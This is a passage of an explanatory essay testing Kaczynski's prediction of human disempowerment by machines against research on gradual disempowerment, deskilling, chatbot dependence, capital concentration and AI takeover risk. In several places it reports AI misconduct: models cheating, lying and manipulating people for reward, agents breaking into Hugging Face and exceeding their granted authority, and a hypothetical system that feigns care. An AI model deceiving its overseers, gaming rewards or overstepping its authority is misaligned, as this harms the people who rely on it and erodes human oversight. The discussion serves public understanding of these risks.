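States also depend on people to be taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and they may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this dependence. Kaczynski makes a cruder version of the same point in paragraph 119, where he explains why the system feeds people.

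The account of culture is more speculative. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, which could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce the same behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

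The third claim is the most important because it means that people's explicit influence depends on their implicit influence. A strike works when the employer has nobody else to do the job, and a boycott works when customers have money to withhold. Protesters have less leverage if the state can do without their cooperation. Elections could also continue but decide less and less, even though the law guarantees people's votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean.

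It is hard to test how much of people's influence is implicit because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has seen a society without implicit influence. Their nearest comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes and so can pay less attention to their citizens. These states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison shows only part of what might happen.

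#### Competition

Competition might keep people delegating to machines after it has stopped being good for them. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. A country that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning risks falling behind countries that use machines. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives them another reason to automate it.

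In the illustration above, a firm that switched off its machines would pay the cost itself and lose business to its rivals, while everybody shared the benefit. No firm has a reason to go first, even in the first year. The modern argument requires only that the machines' decisions bring better results for the firms and governments that use them, whereas Kaczynski assumes that they bring better results for people in general. The modern argument is stronger than his because it still works when everyone can see the harm.

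#### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to restrain the economy, and on voters and public opinion to restrain the state, may only move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on the state's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. This shifts leverage from citizens to the state. If people instead ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more power over what they read and hear.

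Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more of them. Although its product killed many of its customers, the tobacco industry influenced both law and public attitudes for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest countermeasures, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that bargain on behalf of individuals. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces output, the more people gain by evading it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

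Kulveit and colleagues don't always make clear who ends up in control. They say that control can drift away from humans even while each AI system does what its user asks. If so, the owners of the systems still seem to be giving the orders, and the outcome looks more like elite control than machine autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will do far too much work, too quickly, for anyone to oversee closely. Competition also matters, because an owner who would go bankrupt by overruling his machines has very little effective control over them, despite his formal authority. An owner with no serious rivals would have much more.

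### Evidence from colonoscopies and conversations

Evidence that people become worse at a task after using AI for it would support the third step of Kaczynski's argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a literature search that found direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues published that study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025.

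A study compared colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland before and after they introduced software that points out suspicious growths during the examination. It included only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. There were 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

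Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. But the study was observational, not a randomised trial, and the patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. According to a press release on Scimex, the researchers themselves stressed the limits of this design.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

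| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The trial could have missed a modest effect, because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

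The two results may well be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If that is right, the effects of switching off would include a period of poorer work, followed by recovery. That would be far less serious than suicide, at least while there are still doctors who learned the job without AI.

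The Polish study also fits Kaczynski's argument poorly because his argument depends on people losing the ability to judge, and here they had lost only some skill at a task. The doctors could still do the work, researchers could measure how well they did it, and a hospital that disliked the result could remove the software.

#### What people delegate to a chatbot

The second piece of evidence, on personal judgement, comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

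They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill doesn't count, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example by looking for users who asked Claude to settle moral questions or make personal decisions for them.

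To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, the largest category of use.

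Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. In 0.018% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret such a message will not tell the chatbot.

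Separate data from users who rated their conversations suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general.

This last finding complicates Kaczynski's first step, which assumes that people hand over decisions because the machines decide better. These users may have done so because the answers were pleasant or because deciding was a burden. If so, people could come to depend on machines that decide no better than they do, and this could begin earlier than he supposed. However, users' approval is only weak evidence that they would choose such dependence if they saw where it led.

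All this is very far from losing control over a society. A person who lets Claude write her love letters can stop tomorrow, and nobody else's food or electricity depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and how far legislation has become too complex for people to follow. A steady rise in all of these, together with failed attempts to reverse it, would be much stronger evidence of lost control than a decline in doctors' skill at colonoscopy.

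### Resistance

A sociological objection is that people would resist losing control. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences says that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out negative feedback, in which a growing harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. He argues that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although disruptive technology has repeatedly led people to organise against it.

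Jedlička's historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection against AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better organised than past ones because many of them are highly skilled. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, so the outcome would depend on a political struggle between the two groups.

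He adds that the reaction could come before the technology. If enough people believe superhuman AI is close, their fear may produce upheaval, new laws or a halt to development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed moment when AI progress escapes human control. A prediction that machines will take over could therefore help prevent the takeover.

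The outcome may also differ between countries. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of human influence, but Jedlička points out that the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A country that had delegated less to machines could preserve skills and methods that others had lost, which would make it easier for them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues fear, however, that countries that delegate less will fall behind economically, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people have the least influence.

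Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about conflict, but it does discuss revolution as a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make revolution harder. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. The Hollywood writers could put pressure on the studios by striking because the studios needed their scripts. Otherwise, a strike would have achieved very little. People still have this kind of leverage if they resist early, but they may have lost it by the time the harm is obvious.

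Jedlička's own examples are not very encouraging either. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. He also concedes that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. He gives good reasons to doubt that the drift would be smooth and uniform, but weaker reasons to expect that people would be in control in the end.

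### Slow adoption and retained control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that control will drift to machines in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology far more slowly than laboratories invent it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, since owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

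Slow adoption does not by itself refute Kaczynski, because the drift he describes could happen at any speed. In the illustration, when dependence grew half as fast, switching the machines off stopped being worthwhile after 27 years instead of 13. The extra years help only if people use them to keep alternatives working or to improve their control.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. They argue that people can control a machine without either approving every decision or trusting it completely. Engineers already limit what a system may access, build in automatic cut-outs and audit its performance, without understanding each thing it does. A person can run a chemical plant safely this way, although she could never adjust all the valves herself. This is a direct answer to Kaczynski's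 third step, because people could keep a machine's decisions within bounds even if they were unable to make those decisions themselves.

The main dispute is over how competition affects this kind of control. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms with less oversight will beat firms with more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI is usually bad business, since it makes expensive mistakes and attracts regulators. Both views can be true in different industries. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the harm is visible and people can blame the car's maker. When thousands of firms each let software decide whom to hire or what to lend, the harm may be spread so thinly that no customer, court or regulator can trace it to any one firm. Control seems most likely to fail in the second kind of case, where the machines are doing exactly what each firm wants.

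Some people who build AI now share the worry about drift. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. He believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, was arriving, and that AI could still leave people with more agency, but that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to. Kulveit and colleagues describe this difficulty, in which a company can see the danger and still have little reason to stop before its competitors do.

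Wang also feared that people might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, which could happen quickly and without a long period of dependence. AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them on several occasions in 2026, but that is closer to machines seizing power, the route Kaczynski set aside.

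## What would become of people if machines decide

If machines gain effective control, by whatever route, people's lives will depend on how the machines use it. In 1995, Kaczynski refused to predict this and wrote only that people would be at the machines' mercy. Others have guessed, and twenty years later he did too.

### What follows from not knowing

People could be at the machines' mercy and still benefit, just as a patient under anaesthetic is at the surgeon's mercy and usually wakes up better off. If people knew nothing about the machines, they would have no more reason to expect ruin than paradise, and Kaczynski would have been right not to predict the outcome.

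Human beings need breathable air, moderate temperatures, and somewhere to grow food. A machine could have many different goals, meaning outcomes it reliably acts to bring about, and most of them don't require keeping the planet comfortable for people. Many would be easier to achieve with more land and energy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that resources and continued operation can help a system complete its task, so it may seek them without hostility to people. They add that this depends on the system, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

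This is some reason for pessimism. But there is also reason for optimism, because people choose how to train the machines and which ones to keep. How much that helps depends on how well the training works.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS that if companies race without restraint, the chance of people losing control in the next few decades is far above 50%. These estimates are personal judgements about different events, since people could lose control and survive.

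### Moravec and the price of land

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that machines could ruin people without wishing them any harm. In a passage from *Robot* (1999) that Joy quotes, he compares people to the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama joined the continent to North America, placental mammals from the north, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would push the prices of these beyond what people could afford. According to a review in The Futurist (1999), he expected people to own these companies "only nominally".

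An imaginary island shows how this could happen. It has 100 equal plots of land and 50 inhabitants, each of whom earns $10,000 a year and needs the crop of one plot to live. Robots farm the land for free, so food costs only the rent of the land. A plot rents for whatever a robot company could earn by covering it with solar panels and computers. This rent starts at $1,000 a year and doubles every five years. The last column gives the share of the island's total rent that the government would have to pass on to the inhabitants so that they could eat.

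| Year | Rent of a plot | What an inhabitant lacks | Share of rents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | Nothing | 0% |
| 15 | $8,000 | Nothing | 0% |
| 20 | $16,000 | $6,000 | 19% |
| 25 | $32,000 | $22,000 | 34% |
| 30 | $64,000 | $54,000 | 42% |

Without a tax, the inhabitants can no longer afford food after about 17 years, although the island is richer than ever and farming costs no more than before. Doubling the harvest would give them only five more years, because rents double in that time.

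The share of rents the inhabitants need keeps rising but never passes 50%, because they need half of the plots. If they needed only 1% of the land, 1% of the rents would always be enough. An inhabitant who owns her plot needs no help, as long as the law protects her title.

Moravec thought taxes could save people too. *Robot* says that governments could support them "in high style" on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. He had described the arrangement more fully in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, in which the prices of basic goods fall because robots make them cheaply and customers have lost their wages. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford. People in the essay are therefore threatened by lost income, rather than by the price of scarce resources as in the book, but money from the robot companies would help with either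 problem.

In the essay, people tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Robots never get the vote. Lawmakers require the companies to build the law into their software, including an instruction to unite against any company that breaks it. Moravec thinks machines designed this way would be happy to obey.

He also mentions two weaknesses. A community that taxes too heavily will drive its companies away, so communities have to compete for them. Companies that study their customers closely enough to please them will also be able to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers". The voters who are supposed to control the companies would then get many of their opinions from those companies.

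### Relative, absolute and permanent disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two conditions people could end up in. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, and may even grow richer through investments or state payments, but their share of economic influence keeps shrinking. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building computers for calculations that no human understands or has any use for. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

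In Moravec's route to absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy. In another, the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on. Money might not help then, because even a diabetic with a generous pension couldn't buy insulin if nobody made it.

Sienicki and Sienicki focus more on whether people could recover. They define permanent human disempowerment as people permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people survive and prosper. Handing decisions to machines doesn't by itself meet this definition, since people may still be able to replace the machines or change the arrangement.

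If the islanders receive their share of the rents but have no say in anything else, they are relatively disempowered. If they also have no realistic way to regain a say, they are permanently disempowered. Their comfort is then less secure than it looks, because they could do nothing if the payments stopped.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction separately, because more would have to go wrong for it to happen. People live in many places and can adapt. High prices alone, for example, would not starve a farmer who grows her own food on her own land. Machines would also have to take the land, poison it, or tax her until she had to sell.

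### Kaczynski's theory of competition

Kaczynski had earlier said that nobody could guess what would happen to people, but in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) he argued that competition would decide it. He had set out the theory behind this in an essay, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), which shares its title with a chapter of the book.

Kaczynski's theory is about self-propagating systems, which tend to promote their own survival and propagation, either by growing or by producing new systems like themselves. Examples include wolf packs, nations, companies and political parties. Systems with traits that help them survive tend to outlast the others, even if nobody intends this. Kaczynski admits that this is a tautology.

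He then claims that, in the short term, natural selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for long-term consequences. His example is a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can feed more people and raise a bigger army, so it defeats neighbours that spare their trees. Reckless kingdoms therefore take over the region, and all of them collapse when the forest is gone.

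Fast transport and communication now allow a few such systems to operate worldwide. Kaczynski expects them to fight for power with modern technology until they have destroyed almost all complex life, perhaps leaving only bacteria, algae and other simple organisms. He says he cannot prove his propositions but finds them plausible.

Kaczynski also considers what would happen to people if the world-system survived. To be worth keeping, they would have to be more useful than any machine relative to their upkeep, which is high because people need food, housing, schooling and sleep.

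He recognises the obvious objection that governments already support many people who do no useful work, such as the old and the severely disabled. He replies that these systems still need the majority, who feel compassion for such people and would bitterly resent a system that might one day throw them away too. Once everyone is useless, no system gains anything by respecting those feelings, so he expects systems to get rid of people, possibly in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. For this to happen, machines would only have to be better at the technical decisions that keep the competing systems powerful, even if they couldn't understand music or make conversation.

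Kaczynski's manifesto imagined a ruthless or humane elite that outlives everyone else, but his later book says that systems will eliminate useless humans "elite or not". He doesn't explain in detail how an elite would lose its position. Presumably a company that pays for its owners' comforts grows more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything, and eventually loses to it.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* argues that evolution would shape machines able to act on their own and improve their own designs, just as it shapes living things, most of which live close to the edge of survival. It concludes that nobody should expect a paradise in which robot servants meet every human need.

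### Does competition have to eliminate people?

The more growth a group of machines gives up to support people, the faster it falls behind a rival that supports no one. For example, two groups of the same size might each be able to grow by 30% a year if they reinvested everything. If one gives up 1% of that growth to support people, it grows by 29.7% a year and is still 79% as large as its rival after a century. If it gives up half, it grows by 15% a year and is only 9% as large as its rival after 20 years.

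Kaczynski's conclusion is much more plausible if people need a large part of the resources that machines could use. If machines find energy and materials in space, as Moravec expected, supporting people on Earth could take only a tiny share of what the machines have. But even that small handicap might be fatal to machines that support people, if their rivals were otherwise equal and the larger one always destroyed the smaller.

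It is also doubtful whether natural selection works on companies and states in the way Kaczynski's argument requires. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the selfish machine* calls competition between empires only a marginal case of natural selection, because an empire conquers its neighbours but does not produce small offspring that inherit its traits.

Kaczynski uses a similar point when he doubts that a world-system could achieve the kind of cooperation found among the cells of a mammal. Mammals, he argues, are the product of many millions of rounds of selection, whereas there would be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of global systems, and the failure of a few could bring down all the rest. But if there are too few systems for selection to produce cooperation, there may also be too few for it to produce ruthlessness reliably. Luck, geography and deliberate design could matter more. Kaczynski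 could reply that the global systems would have become ruthless while they were still small and numerous. That is possible, but it makes the result much less certain than he claims.

#### Agreements and laws

The kingdoms in Kaczynski's example have no treaty and no common ruler. A law binding all of them could remove the advantage of cutting down the most trees. Similarly, a tax on every robot company puts none of them at a disadvantage.

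Kaczynski thinks rivals would find such agreements very hard to reach and enforce, and he points out that the leading powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons or to limit carbon dioxide. His examples are fair but selective. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each could have gained a little by continuing to make them. Substitutes were available and the cost was modest, so the case is more like supporting people when doing so costs little than like giving up a decisive weapon.

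Laws have another weakness once machines run the government, the courts and the police, because the machines then also decide whether to enforce the tax. Laws could then protect people from the effects of competition only if the machines want to protect people or gain something by it.

#### A single winner

One system might also defeat or absorb all its rivals. Kaczynski gives three reasons why the resulting peace would not last. The world would still be so complex and tightly connected that a small failure could spread everywhere. Without an outside enemy, the winner's own parts would start fighting one another, as political parties often split after a victory. New rivals would keep arising and learn to avoid detection, as drug cartels and terrorist networks do.

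His second reason assumes that the parts seek power for themselves. Politicians do, but a million copies of a machine designed to pursue a common goal may not. He thinks the tendency would persist in machines because it comes from natural selection, but copies made to a design need not have competed in that way. As for new rivals, cartels and terrorists have done great damage without overthrowing any of the strongest states, and a machine government could probably watch for challengers far more closely than any human one. A single system could still fall apart, but the theory doesn't show that it must do so soon, and while it lasted, what happened to people would depend on its goals.

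### Machines that want people to flourish

In the favourable case, machines want people to do well. It would then hardly matter that people had become useless, because the machines would support them anyway. The machines might not have to care very much. If people need 1% of the world's resources, a machine could provide for them and use the other 99% for something else.

Developers would have to give the machines this aim and make sure it lasts as the machines redesign themselves. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is doubtful about present methods. He co-invented a standard technique for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating,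 the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, though the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This judgement is about machines trained by methods like today's, so it leaves open whether someone could ever build a machine that reliably cares about people.

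Well-meaning machines would also have to compete successfully with any that were not well-meaning. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control. Barak hopes that trustworthy AI can keep ahead of the rest, so that no untrustworthy system becomes strong enough to endanger the world, but he thinks society will not manage this on its current path. If it did, the trustworthy machines could use some of their resources to help people without losing to their rivals.

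#### Care that leaves nothing to do

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines that have a benevolent aim and keep to it. An inventor named Sledge, who has seen a war devastate his planet, builds robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots spread from world to world and do everything for everyone. They take away kitchen knives, cars and scientific research because these can hurt people. When Sledge tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. The main character, Underhill, then assures the robots that he is perfectly happy, so that they won't operate on him too.

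The story shows that "guard people from harm" is a poor description of what people want, though it is not evidence about what real machines would do. The robots have not malfunctioned, and no competitor has forced them to behave badly. Sledge's instructions to them left out everything people value besides safety, including deciding for themselves what to risk. He also made the robots impossible to correct. Underhill is healthy and will never go hungry, but he is permanently disempowered in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense.

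Moravec was much more cheerful about having nothing to do. In *The Age of Robots*, he points to the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do most of the work and most citizens seem happy simply to live their lives. He also thinks that hunter-gatherers in good locations had plenty of free time, and that this prepared people well to be idle and rich. His examples are some evidence that people can live well without needing to work, but they don't answer Williamson, because Moravec's pensioners can still vote and take up dangerous hobbies, which Underhill can't do.

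#### Teslo on the "Handover"

The writer Ruxandra Teslo worries about machines that would provide for people and govern them. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), in November 2026 she described a "Handover" of authority to superintelligent AI, after which people might be safe and comfortable but have little influence over important public decisions. An engineer who worked on advanced models at an AI company had told her that he expected human authority to disappear and preferred this to extinction.

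Teslo objects that people who give up oversight could not know whether the system would keep using its power in their interests. They would have to trust it indefinitely, and so would later generations, who never agreed to the arrangement. Rost (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, arguing that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are of comparable intelligence. Voters can often tell when a minister is lying or incompetent, but they might have no way to tell with a superintelligence.

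Her objection means that good results so far would be weak evidence about the future, because a system that only pretended to care might produce the same results until it no longer had a reason to pretend. It doesn't prove that the machines would turn out badly.

Teslo also says that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have tended to succeed by handing more over to AI. Roon's argument is close to Kaczynski's theory, except that people still run the competing organisations and could agree to stop.

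### What depends on aims and what on competition

The machines' aims and the competition among them both affect whether people survive. Competition matters less if one system dominates or if supporting people takes very few resources.

| | Machines want people to flourish | Machines are indifferent to people |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | People live well while the aim lasts | People survive only if they are useful or not in the way |
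| Many rivals, people cost little | People probably survive, since caring is a small handicap | People survive where they keep enough land or income |
| Many rivals, people cost a lot | Caring machines lose ground unless all of them share the cost | Machines price people out, as Moravec feared |

Kaczynski's later prediction is most convincing in the bottom row. Even there, caring machines could agree to share the burden, which would be easier if they could inspect one another's designs and check that none were cheating. His theory predicts little about the top row, where his original refusal to guess seems wiser.

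In every one of these cases, however, people lose political agency. Kinder machines or weaker competition could make people's lives longer and more comfortable without giving them back a say in how they are governed. People would regain that say only if the machines chose to return it. A machine that wanted people to flourish might do so if it thought flourishing included self-government.

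## How human control could narrow to a small elite

If people keep control of the machines, it matters which people have it. In paragraph 174, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to run the large systems, as he thinks it already does, but he offers little argument for this. His earlier point that one vote among millions decides nothing shows at most that ordinary people have a small say now, not that full automation would shrink the group in charge or let it ignore everyone else. Economists and AI researchers have since suggested how both could happen.

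### Owning the machines

Power could narrow to a small elite without anyone planning it, because machines have owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

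Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines have needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so growing inequality corrects itself. They compare owning capital to owning an oasis in a desert where a few people own all the water. An owner who digs a new oasis sells more water, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total than before. In rich countries, the owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of all income.

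Full automation would end this correction. An additional robot would be useful even with nobody to operate it, so owners could keep accumulating robots without lowering their returns. Their share of income would then rise towards 100%, as in the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, where labour's share falls towards zero. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might still be high in absolute terms. But almost all income would depend on what a person owns.

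Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If machines did all the work and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

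Rich and poor Americans hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which play no part in making robots or computers. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. New AI companies are often private, so most small investors can't buy shares in them.

Inequality could then keep growing as long as some fortunes grow faster than others. Suppose two families start with $1 million each. One fortune grows by 7% a year and the other by 5%, perhaps because the second family spends more or can't get into the best private investments.

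| Years | Fortune growing at 7% | Fortune growing at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| 37 | $12 million | $6 million | 2 |
| 74 | $149 million | $37 million | 4 |
| 111 | $1,826 million | $225 million | 8 |

The ratio between the two families' wealth doubles about every 37 years, because 1.07/1.05 raised to the power of 37 is about 2. The family whose wealth grows more slowly ends up 225 times as rich as it began, but its share of their combined wealth falls from a half to about a ninth. Under full automation, returns could be much higher. If both growth rates were five times as high, at 35% and 25%, the ratio would double every nine years.

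In the past, heirs often squandered their fortunes, and new entrepreneurs often overtook the old rich. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less. Families can set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money, and once machines do the work of entrepreneurs, whoever owns the machines gets the profits. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to people who were already rich at the transition, or to their heirs. Within this group, the wealth would go to those who saved the most and took enough risk to keep their fortunes growing but not enough to go bankrupt.

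Poor countries would also have trouble catching up. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than the richest ones, because importing equipment made their workers much more productive. This advantage disappears when production no longer needs workers.

All this explains extreme inequality better than it explains rule by a tiny elite. One per cent of American households is more than a million households, and at growth rates like those in the table, a handful of them would take generations to become much richer than the rest. Most shareholders also have very little control over their companies. Someone who owns a thousandth of an AI company is rich but can't decide what its machines do.

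### Whether wealth would turn into control

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on several assumptions, including ones about how easily machines replace workers, how returns differ between investors, who really pays a tax, and whether countries can coordinate. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht complains that he kept losing track of them. Some could fail without the others. For example, if AI made it cheap to pool small savings and invest them as well as a billionaire's, much of the gap in returns would close. Trammell and Patel accept that this might happen but doubt that the gap would vanish.

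Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything alongside stable property rights. He thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than a world of hoarded capital. He also points out that people found new and valuable work when machines took over farming, but that precedent doesn't help if machines can do the new work too. His point about property is serious, because a title to a robot factory is worth something only while somebody enforces it.

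A government strong enough to protect a trillionaire's factories is also strong enough to tax what they produce. Inequality can therefore keep growing only if the owners influence the government or can move their capital out of its reach.

Trammell and Patel think that moving capital would be easy. Capital already moves more readily than workers, and robot factories wouldn't have to be near a skilled workforce. High returns would also let investors shift their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and he puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5%, it takes him around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other. At a return of 100%, it takes no more than a year. They conclude that a steep tax on capital would have to be global. Today a group of large economies can punish a tax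 haven at little cost to themselves, but under full automation the haven might attract so much capital that it outgrew all of them.

They are more hopeful about people's influence over the government. While democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become politically easier, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. They also reject the view that democracy must fail once workers lose their economic importance, because people can also have power through their ability to do a great deal of damage, and AI might spread that ability widely. They mention biological weapons as an example of the danger, and hope that a society could give people enough power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world.

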